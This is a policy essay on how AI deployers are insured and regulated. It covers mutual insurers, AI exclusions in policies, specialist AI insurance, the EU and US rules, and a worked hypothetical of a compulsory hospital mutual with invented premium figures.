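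Withdrawing cover can have drastic effects. In 2010 Maywood, a small city near Los Angeles, lost its cover after a run of claims, many of them about its police. It closed its police department and paid the county sheriff to patrol instead. A pool will rarely want to go this far, and a department that knows this may ignore the threat. The pool also learns mainly about incidents that lead to claims, and it pays nothing for police misconduct if the victims don't sue.

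Large American law firms set up a mutual called ALAS in 1979. It advises firms on matters such as conflicts of interest and which clients to turn away. Its members are sophisticated and fairly similar, and a very large claim against one can affect what the others pay.

Doctors have gone further in learning from claims. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice cases, with better practices that helped to reduce deaths sharply. Many of them work for insurers or AI insurance companies, so they have an interest in such precedents. Still, the example suggests that insurers' shared claims data can reveal patterns in professional mistakes that no single hospital would notice.

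### The conditions behind the successes

Nuclear power has almost everything that makes self-policing easier. Its few companies do similar work, share large losses and a fragile reputation, and face a regulator ready to step in. Trout (2024) attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, public trust and the threat of regulation.

Peer pressure depends on members knowing each other, so the number of members matters. INPO can put all the chief executives in one room, while BG BAU has about 600,000 members. Members also need to be similar enough to learn from each other's mistakes. The oil-spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because their locations and technology varied more and they might not want rivals to see their technology. It also insisted that the industry's lobbying group should not run any such body.

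Members of a mutual have a reason to watch each other when they share large losses, as they do in nuclear power and shipping. A German bakery pays so little towards another bakery's accident that it has no reason to ask what happened. A shared reputation can also give members a reason to watch each other, but it seems less essential. Shipping mutuals still have some control over their members even though customers do not stop using ships when one sinks.

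An outside regulator, or at least a court, matters most when the victims are not members. Factory mutuals managed with little help from the state because fires damaged their members' own buildings. In most of the other cases, the mutual had no reason to prevent harm to workers, coastlines or suspects until someone made its members pay for it.

The BGs lack several of these conditions and compensate with legal powers. A deployer mutual for hospitals would have members that use AI in similar ways, but there might be thousands of them, and patients might not blame every hospital for one hospital's mistake. Such a mutual would probably need powers closer to a BG's than to INPO's.

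These cases are also a biased sample, because people write about self-policing that lasted. *Changing Business as Usual* gives two examples that went badly. In one, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme that began in 2004. The SEC ended it four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns badly misjudged how a fall in house prices would affect them. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

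In the other example, electric utilities opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal plants and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and was a member of INPO at the time.

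## Who insures and regulates AI deployers now?

In late 2026, most AI deployers rely on insurance policies that they bought for other reasons and that seldom mention AI. They need some insurance because they can recover very little from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Other large developers offer similar terms. Under such terms, a clinic that pays $20,000 a year for a model and owes an injured patient $2 million could recover at most $20,000 from the developer. Several developers protect customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for injuries, discrimination or fraud.

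### What ordinary policies might cover

A business usually buys several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim. The table shows which of a hospital's policies might cover some AI failures.

| What goes wrong | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|
| A model misses a tumour | Professional liability (malpractice) |
| A delivery robot knocks over a visitor | General liability |
| A chatbot reveals patients' records | Cyber |
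| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Employment practices liability |
| A clerk sends money after a video call with a faked finance director | Crime |

Cover is uncertain because few of these policies were written with AI in mind. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers absorbed AI losses under ordinary policies because the wording didn't exclude them. Insurance lawyers call this silent cover.

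A deployer with silent cover gets protection without paying extra, but may not know whether it is insured until after a loss. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, deletes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital's cyber policy may cover damage by a "user" of its network, but if the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer could argue that the agent was neither. Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, found that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave significant AI harms uncovered.

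Silent cover also does little to make deployers careful. Respondents to a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, said insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. If an insurer never asks whether a hospital's radiologists check an AI model's output, it can't charge the hospital more for skipping those checks.

### How the new exclusions work

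Insurers have begun to add exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy. The main American ones come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording. ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025, for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, stops a general liability policy from covering three kinds of harm arising from generative AI: bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.

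A narrower version, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only the last category. It excludes injury "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'", which it defines as a machine-based system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". That clearly includes a chatbot, but it is less clear whether a model that marks possible tumours on an X-ray creates a "response".

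The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even if AI is only one of several causes. For instance, if a builder uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job, the exclusion might apply to a later injury claim.

Some insurers have gone further. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI. CSIS objects to similar wording from the insurer W. R. Berkley because a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by alleging that AI was involved. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Berkley's exclusion also applies to claims about a customer's own policies and procedures for AI. A company sued over its AI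 rules for staff would then have no cover, whether the rules were careless or good.

An exclusion in one policy doesn't affect a policyholder's other policies. A hospital with the CG 40 47 exclusion in its general liability policy may still have malpractice cover for a missed tumour, if its malpractice insurer hasn't also added an exclusion.

### How common are they?

Insurers have quickly filed many generative AI exclusions with state regulators, but it is much harder to tell how many customers have them in their policies. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were in force and that only Minnesota had none. A national insurer can create dozens of records by filing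 the same form in many states. CSIS puts the number of insurance groups that have filed exclusions at more than 60.

State regulators rarely reject these requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding by the news site The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of them. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", covers filings up to April and reports that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. Many of the rest may have been awaiting a decision, which would make the two figures compatible.

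Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Insurers often file forms to keep in reserve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Verisk's head of liability told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the ISO exclusions. Some may hold back because a policy without AI cover is harder to sell. So none of these counts measures how many businesses have lost cover. More exclusions may follow, since Verisk is also considering forms for AI agents.

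### Specialist AI insurance

There is a small market for policies that explicitly cover AI. The oldest product is aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a performance threshold, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes aiSure as backing a guarantee that an AI seller gives its customers. Suppose a supplier guarantees a hospital that its model will find 95% of the tumours in a regular test, but the model finds only 91%. The supplier would owe the hospital an agreed sum, which Munich Re would cover. A patient whose tumour the model missed would still have to claim against the hospital. The paper describes the size of the cover only as "mid-market".

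The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, works more like the factory mutuals, which inspected a mill before they would insure it. To get its insurance, a company must have its AI agent certified against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Outside assessors test the agent every quarter. The insurance covers losses when the agent fails, up to $50 million per customer. One customer is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

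Other sellers ask for less or cover different things:

- **Armilla** covers poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million.
- **Testudo** covers lawsuits over generative AI and aims at medium-sized and large companies that use it.
- **HSB**, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.
- **AXA XL** added AI to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models. A firm whose staff use ChatGPT gets nothing from it.

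Most of what is known about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly public materials. They found a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and a little over half of those were claims to offer cover. AIUC appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re 12. If a product page said that a policy "covers AI hallucination", Leung and colleagues generally counted that threat as covered without seeing the contract. They call their totals an upper bound and warn that the totals don't predict what an insurer would pay.

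Few insurance claims exist to check the marketing against. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as describing "very limited claim activity to date" in October 2026. Neither Leung and colleagues nor CSIS offers evidence that agents certified against AIUC-1 cause fewer losses than others. AIUC-1 may well be a good standard, but its effect on accidents is even less certain than that of the BGs' risk classes.

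The coverage limits are also modest. CSIS contrasts them with lawsuits that run into billions of dollars, though the largest of those lawsuits are against developers. A $50 million limit would cover most single accidents for a typical deployer. None of the products in Leung and colleagues' study covers the total loss when one faulty model causes claims from many customers at once.

### Will insurers adapt without help?

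CSIS thinks insurance has become the main regulator of AI deployment in the United States and is "regulating by withdrawal". Many firms can't undertake an activity they can't insure, because customers and landlords demand proof of insurance. CSIS argues that, in the past, insurers gave building owners fire cover if they met a fire code. With AI, most insurers are securing the right to exclude the risk before anyone has written an equivalent code.

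The diagnosis draws on Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association. They found that generative AI does badly on three standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. The largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too big, and customers know far more about their use of AI than insurers do. CSIS considers the last problem the most fundamental, because an insurer that can't check how a customer uses AI can't price that use. Demand does not seem to be the obstacle. In a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. (People are freer with money in surveys than at renewal.)

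CSIS wants governments to do four things:

1. build a database of AI incidents
2. bring federal and state officials together to agree how broad exclusions should be
3. prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses
4. license independent organisations to verify AI systems.

The last idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit that also paid for the CSIS research. That is a reason to treat CSIS's enthusiasm for verifiers with some caution, though the diagnosis may still be right.

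The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are much less worried. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that fears about AI cover will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and that explicit AI insurance is starting small, as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

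Recent events give them some support. New products keep appearing without government help, and few insurers are known to have enforced an exclusion. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and that deployers can't wait that long.

The kind of market that develops also matters. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI website, presents cyber insurance as a success because insurers required better security from their customers. But CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

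Abraham and Sharkey could therefore be right that deployers will find insurance, even if nobody makes deployers more careful. Their prediction is more reassuring for a hospital worried about being sued than for patients, who want to avoid injury.

### Deployers' duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on developers, which it calls providers, but it also regulates deployers. The main duties, in Article 26, apply to deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A deployer must:

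- follow the developer's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears to pose a serious risk
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using such a system in their workplace.

Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. A company that breaks its Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

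None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The earlier date would apply to a hospital's hiring software, and the later one would normally apply to its X-ray model, which is a medical device. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its transparency rules already apply.

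Even in 2028, the duties will be general. The hospital will have to give oversight of its X-ray model to a competent person, but Article 26 does not specify whether that person must read every image the model marks as clear. Article 26 is general in the way the BGs' Vorschrift 1 is, but it has no rules and guidance from the sector to supplement it.

The Act does not compensate victims either. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU has revised its law on defective products to include software, which may help people claim against developers. But someone harmed by a hospital's careless use of a model that works properly still has to rely on national law.

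### The American approach and Connecticut's pilot

The United States has no general federal law on how organisations may use AI. Deployers must obey the laws that already apply to them, such as those on discrimination and medical negligence, and courts work out how those laws apply to AI. Recent legislation has focused on developers. Illinois and New York now require the largest developers to have outside audits, and a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would require them to hire licensed verifiers.

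The insurance industry is a partial exception. In 2023 the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should govern and test the AI they use. Insurers haven't yet given their customers similar guidance.

Section 47 of Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI models against safety standards. The state may approve up to five. The pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031.

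Each applicant proposes its own standards. It must describe the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk, and choose measurements and targets that show whether a model meets that level. For example, a verifier for medical AI might limit the share of tumours that a model can miss. The verifier must also have a procedure for reassessing a model if its training data or intended use changes materially. The state can remove a verifier whose methods prove ineffective.

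Companies join voluntarily, and the benefit is modest. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, a company can show the court that its model had been verified against that risk. The court decides how much weight to give this evidence. The company can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency, and can't use it at all if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

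The pilot suits developers better than deployers. CSIS describes it as verifying "specific AI deployments", but the law refers throughout to AI models. Verifying a model would not reveal that a hospital gives its radiologists ten seconds per image. Companies will also choose their own verifiers, which Weil regards as a conflict of interest (*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026). The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it begins, so there may be few verified models and even fewer accidents to study.

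### Who writes the rules, checks them and pays?

The table shows who would do a BG's jobs for a hospital that uses an X-ray model.

| Arrangement | Who writes rules for hospitals' use of AI | Who checks | Who pays an injured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice insurance | Usually nobody | The insurer, if it asks | The insurer, unless it excludes AI |
| AIUC | AIUC, for AI agents in any sector | Outside assessors | The insurer, up to the limit |
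| EU AI Act, from 2028 | Nobody; the same duties cover all sectors | National authorities | Nobody under the Act |
| Connecticut's pilot | A verifier could, though mainly for models | The verifier | Nobody under the pilot |

AIUC comes closest to a BG, since it combines a standard, regular tests and insurance. But participation is voluntary, and the hospitals most in need of inspection are probably the least likely to apply. Its standard is also organised by technology rather than by sector, so a hospital and a call centre that use similar agents would start from the same requirements, although their mistakes do very different damage.

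The public schemes can set duties or approve standards, but they leave compensation to the courts. Winning in court helps a patient only if the hospital or its insurer can pay. A large hospital probably can, but a small clinic whose insurer has excluded AI may be judgment-proof, or too poor to pay for the harm it caused. The clinic would then have less financial reason to prevent that harm.

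## What would a mutual for AI deployers look like?

A compulsory mutual could insure a small clinic whose insurer has excluded AI from its coverage, and could also write rules for how the clinic uses AI. Several people have proposed mutuals for AI, but most of them propose insuring developers.

### Existing proposals

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes the scheme closest to the BGs. It would create compulsory pools for finance, human resources and healthcare, modelled on the shipping clubs. Each pool would include AI vendors as well as deployers.

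Organisations would have to join if they passed a threshold, such as using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. A large hospital chain might belong to two pools, one for its patients and one for its job applicants. Contributions would depend on how many people a member's AI affects and on precautions such as bias audits and human oversight. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Afroze would start with voluntary membership, perhaps in finance, and phase in compulsory membership over several years. The paper doesn't estimate losses or premiums, so it is hard to say whether these limits are realistic.

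Trout wants frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, to form a mutual and insure each other against catastrophes. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses working for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but says that the research came first and that AIUC didn't fund it.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in the form of a group captive, an insurer that several firms set up to cover themselves. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and a government backstop would add cover. Deployers would buy ordinary commercial insurance.

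*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also starts with frontier developers, who would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones.

Leung and colleagues think captives or risk retention groups, which are American liability insurers owned by their members, are plausible in sectors whose members face similar AI risks. Members would share the cost of routine losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones. Deployers could join, but membership would be voluntary.

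| Proposal | Who would be insured | Compulsory? | Main losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afroze | Vendors and deployers in one sector | Yes, above a threshold | Harm to outsiders from AI agents |
| Trout | Frontier developers | Insurance would be, but a mutual is only the preferred form | Catastrophes |
| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers | Left open | Catastrophes |
| Stetler | Frontier developers | Private insurance would be | Recurring losses in the pool, extreme ones through the government |
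| Leung and colleagues | Firms with similar AI risks | No | Routine losses |

### Should a mandate include deployers?

Trout argues against a broad mandate, under which many developers and deployers would each have to carry perhaps $100 million of liability insurance. If the law also let insurers exclude risks freely, Trout expects several problems:

- Insurers would compete for customers by charging too little, then wait to see what claims came in.
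- With their cover spread over so many policyholders, insurers would do less to make each one safer.
- The largest technology companies would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and are too dependent on it to restrain it.
- Insurers would exclude catastrophes, the risks that Trout thinks firms neglect most.

Trout does see one benefit. Insurers would probably take AI risks out of their ordinary policies and insure them separately, so businesses would know what they were covered for.

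Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers. They would need about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and could not use pure captives. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit a year, or $12 million to $20 million for $200 million of cover. Insurers probably wouldn't sell much more than $500 million, so developers would have good reason to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

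AIUC would probably gain more customers from a broad mandate than from this one, so Trout's conclusion doesn't obviously serve Trout's employer.

The BGs show that a broad mandate can avoid some of these problems. A German builder can't use a captive or move to a cheaper BG, so BGs have no reason to underprice. Trout even cites research in which monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. The objection therefore applies mainly to broad mandates with competing insurers.

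The problem of many small policyholders is harder to avoid. Standard rules help, because BG BAU can require every roofer to cover skylights without studying each firm. But someone still has to check that firms comply, and BG BAU has far too few advisers to visit them all. Hospitals are much larger than roofing firms and there are far fewer of them, so a mutual could inspect them properly, but it probably couldn't inspect every restaurant that uses a chatbot.

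Trout also thinks insurance can add little when accidents are small and happen to customers, since customers already avoid dangerous products. Customer choice works less well in hospitals, because patients can rarely tell which hospitals use AI carelessly. It doesn't protect job applicants at all, because they aren't the employer's customers.

Trout is right that a mutual of deployers could not pay for a catastrophe. A country could have both a narrow mandate for developers and mutuals for some deployers, since the two would deal with different accidents.

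### An example: a mutual for hospitals

A hypothetical country has 600 hospitals, and those that use AI in patient care must all join the same mutual. All the mutual's figures are also invented.

The mutual has no minimum size for members, because small hospitals are the least likely to employ anyone who understands AI. Suppliers are not members. The mutual covers physical injuries to patients that an AI system's output contributed to. It leaves data breaches and hiring discrimination to other policies.

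Some injuries will involve both AI and ordinary malpractice. If a radiologist and a model both miss a tumour, the hospital's malpractice insurer and the mutual could each argue that the other should pay. The mutual therefore pays the claim first and settles the split with the other insurer later.

BGs use wages to measure how much risk a member brings. That would work badly here, since a hospital that replaced staff with AI would pay less as its AI risk grew. The mutual counts cases instead. A case is one examination, prescription or treatment decision for which the hospital used AI. It counts once even if an AI agent takes a hundred steps to complete it.

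Hospitals' software can record cases automatically, and the mutual can check the totals against suppliers' bills. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which insurers get data on customers' AI use from the companies that provide the models. As Trout points out, premiums based on the amount of AI use discourage excessive use even when the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, so a crude count would still help.

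The mutual sorts cases into four classes. The class figure is the compensation, in euros, that it expects to pay per case.

| Class | How the hospital uses AI | Class figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI drafts letters and notes, and staff check them | 0.10 |
| 2 | AI gives an opinion, and a clinician also examines the case | 1 |
| 3 | AI clears some cases that no clinician examines | 4 |
| 4 | AI issues prescriptions, and clinicians check them later or check a sample | 10 |

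A figure of 1 could mean that one case in 100,000 leads to a payment of €100,000. The classes depend on what clinicians do as well as on the technology, because the same model is more dangerous when nobody checks its output. At first the figures would be little more than educated guesses.

### What three members would pay

The mutual divides its costs among its members using the BGs' formula, with cases in place of wages. In one year it spends €40 million on compensation and €8 million on inspection and administration. Its members' cases, multiplied by their class figures, total 40 million units, so each unit costs €1.20.

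| | Rural hospital | City hospital | Hospital group with an online clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 cases | 50,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Class 2 cases | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Class 3 cases | 0 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Class 4 cases | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Units | 25,000 | 300,000 | 650,000 |
| Basic premium | €30,000 | €360,000 | €780,000 |
| Adjustment after inspection | None | 10% discount | 20% surcharge |
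| **Final premium** | **€30,000** | **€324,000** | **€936,000** |

The hospital group has less than half as many cases as the city hospital, but its basic premium is more than twice as high because its online clinic lets AI issue prescriptions.

The adjustments depend on inspections, as nuclear plants' premiums do, because small members have too few claims to judge them by. If each claim costs €100,000, the rural hospital can expect only about one every four years.

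Suppose the city hospital considers having a radiologist read the 40,000 images that its model clears alone. These cases would move from class 3 to class 2, which would cut the basic premium by about €144,000. But if each reading takes €10 of a radiologist's time, the readings would cost €400,000, so the hospital would not do it for the lower premium alone.

It isn't obvious that the mutual should require it either. The readings would prevent about €120,000 of compensation, less than a third of their cost. The rule would be worthwhile only if the harm to patients were more than three times what the mutual pays them. This is possible, since many patients may never learn that a model missed their tumour. But the mutual should first look for a cheaper precaution.

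### Rule 1: staged review, as in Utah

Utah has tried a cheaper approach for AI that renews prescriptions. Doctronic, a health company, may use AI to renew common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, but not controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
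2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

At every stage, patients can ask for a physician, pharmacists can refer a renewal to one, and the system is supposed to refer complicated cases to one. Doctronic reports monthly to the state on how often physicians agreed with the AI, on complaints, and on any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time.

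In April 2026, when Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, so reaching 250 patients isn't enough. The state has set explicit targets for another company, Legion. According to the department, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

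In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that this pilot also has three stages of physician review.

The hospital mutual could apply the same stages whenever a member wants AI to clear images or issue prescriptions without prior review. If the city hospital used Doctronic's numbers for its 40,000 images, radiologists would read about 3,200 to 5,100 of them in the first year, at a cost of €32,000 to €51,000 instead of €400,000. The later stages would help show whether the model was safe enough to keep using, but they would not catch most individual mistakes in time.

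In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody reassessed them. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

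The small number of cases is another weakness. If physicians find no dangerous errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83 (the upper end of a 95% interval). For its class 4 figure, the mutual assumes that only one case in 10,000 leads to compensation, and a review of 250 cases would almost certainly miss a danger that rare.

A mutual could do better by combining its members' results. If 100 hospitals each reviewed 250 cases with the same model and found no dangerous errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would fall to about one in 8,300. It could also choose the later samples itself, so that hospitals don't pick easy cases, and restart the review when the supplier substantially changes the model.

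### Rules 2 and 3: local tests and records

The second rule requires a hospital to test its model before switching to a new version or a new scanner. The hospital runs the model on 500 of its own past images, including at least 100 with confirmed tumours. If the model finds clearly fewer tumours than before, the hospital may not use it until someone has fixed the problem.

The third rule requires the hospital to record the model's version, input and output, and the clinician's decision, for every case. The hospital must also report serious errors to the mutual within seven days and have someone on each shift who can switch the system off.

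These rules need not mention a particular product, so they should outlast the products. An inspector can check all three without being able to judge whether the model is well designed.

### Inspection and sanctions

If €5 million of the mutual's budget pays for 50 inspectors, each covers 12 hospitals. They visit in person, but much of their work is checking members' records. If a radiologist approved 300 images in 20 minutes, for example, an inspector could tell from the times in the log that the review was a formality.

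The mutual has the same sanctions as a BG, from specific orders to fines and surcharges. It can also forbid a hospital to use an AI system until it complies. All this would require a law.

Afroze would instead suspend the cover of members with poor safety practices. That is a strong threat, but a hospital might keep using AI without cover, leaving nobody able to compensate injured patients. Suspending the AI system would be better.

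### Compensating people outside the mutual

Unlike the hospital mutual, a BG pays its members' own workers, who give up the right to sue their employer in return for payment without proof of fault. But deployers' AI often harms outsiders, such as patients, customers and job applicants.

No-fault insurance can cover people other than workers, as Germany's public accident insurers already do for schoolchildren and volunteers. Afroze proposes letting people harmed by AI claim directly from a pool, without proving fault or working out whether the vendor or the deployer was responsible. The alternative is liability cover, under which the mutual pays only when the hospital is legally responsible.

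| | Liability cover | No-fault compensation |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient must show | The hospital was careless, and this caused the injury | AI contributed to the injury |
| Payment | Full damages | Usually less, on a fixed scale |
| Patients paid | Fewer | More |
| How the mutual can save money | Prevent injuries, or defend the hospital in court | Prevent injuries, or dispute the cause |

The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* reports that many scholars of liability law have concluded that the opacity of AI's decisions will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove carelessness or a product defect when AI causes harm. Many patients might therefore get nothing under liability cover, like the workers injured in German factories before 1884. But the article also warns that wider liability would make compensating people through insurance considerably more expensive.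 With €40 million, the hospital mutual could pay 100 patients €400,000 each, or it could follow Bismarck's choice of smaller sums for more people and pay 400 patients €100,000 each.

No-fault compensation would also give the mutual a better reason to write strict rules. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a monopoly liability insurer may therefore prefer low standards, because higher ones would make more of its customers look careless. For instance, if the mutual required local tests, a patient's lawyer could use that rule against a hospital that had skipped one. A mutual that paid whether or not the hospital was careless would not have this reason to keep the rule weak.

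Trout cites American workers' compensation as evidence for clear liability. In the 1910s, states made employers responsible for work injuries, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But the fall has other possible causes, as does the longer decline in American work deaths.

Deciding what caused an injury is harder. If a fitter falls through a skylight, the injury is usually clearly a work accident. A patient with a missed tumour was already ill, so the mutual has to decide whether the model should have found the tumour and whether earlier treatment would have helped. Answering these questions takes much of the time and money that no-fault compensation is meant to save.

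No-fault cover for AI alone would also treat similar patients differently. A patient whose tumour a model missed would be paid without proving fault, while one whose tumour a radiologist missed would have to sue. Patients would then have a reason to blame the AI whenever a hospital had used it.

A sensible first version would pay without proof of fault for a short list of injuries with a clear cause, such as an allergic reaction to a drug that AI prescribed despite an allergy in the patient's record. The mutual would provide ordinary liability cover for everything else, and patients would keep the right to sue over injuries that aren't on the list.

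### Financial losses and discrimination

Other sectors would have different problems. Financial losses are often easier to compensate than injuries. If a bank's AI agent sends a customer's €20,000 to the wrong account, the size of the loss is clear.

Discrimination is much harder to compensate. Afroze suggests fixed payments for people whom a hiring system discriminates against, based partly on the seniority of the job. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5,000 older applicants for 50 jobs. At most 50 of them lost a job, but nobody can tell which ones. Paying each applicant €1,000 would cost €5 million, but €1,000 would be too little for those who would have been hired and a windfall for the rest.

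An employer might also treat these payments as a cost of using the system. A court can order the employer to stop discriminating, so applicants should keep the right to sue even if a mutual pays them something quickly. Employers would then get less for their premiums than BG members do.

### Recovering money from a developer

When a supplier causes the harm, its customers shouldn't have to bear the whole cost. An insurer that has paid a claim can often take over the policyholder's right to seek compensation from whoever was responsible (subrogation).

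Imagine that a supplier updates its X-ray model in March and the new version misses more tumours. The mutual pays €6 million to 30 patients at five hospitals, then looks for the cause:

1. It compares the records of all members that use the model. If misses rose at all five hospitals after the update, the supplier is probably at fault. If they rose at only one hospital, which had just bought a new scanner, the hospital is a likelier culprit.
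2. It runs the missed images through the old and new versions. If the old version finds the tumours, the case against the supplier becomes much stronger.
3. It checks whether the hospitals followed the supplier's instructions and the mutual's rules.
4. It claims the €6 million, or the supplier's share of it.

Trout and colleagues describe a similar method for systems built on a general-purpose model. Investigators can repeat the request on the underlying model without the deployer's software, then check the deployer's data and instructions. This requires detailed logs, which is one reason for the mutual's third rule. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify such an investigation, but a mutual could combine 30 claims and investigate them together.

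Even with good evidence, the mutual might recover little. Suppliers often cap by contract what they owe a customer, and an insurer that takes over the hospital's claim is normally bound by the same cap. Leung and colleagues doubt that developers will accept unlimited liability for everything their customers do with a model.

The law could help by also transferring the patient's claim to the mutual, since the patient never agreed to the cap. It could also require patients to claim only from the hospital's mutual, while letting the mutual recover from the supplier. Trout and colleagues note that laws directing all claims to one party generally allow such recovery.

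In Afroze's scheme, vendors belong to the pool, which can recover money from a vendor that concealed a known flaw or from a deployer that ignored the rules on human oversight. A mutual made up only of hospitals would have to claim against the vendor as an outside party. It would still need a way to recover money from its own members, as the BGs do after gross negligence. Otherwise, a hospital could ignore the rules and leave the others to pay.

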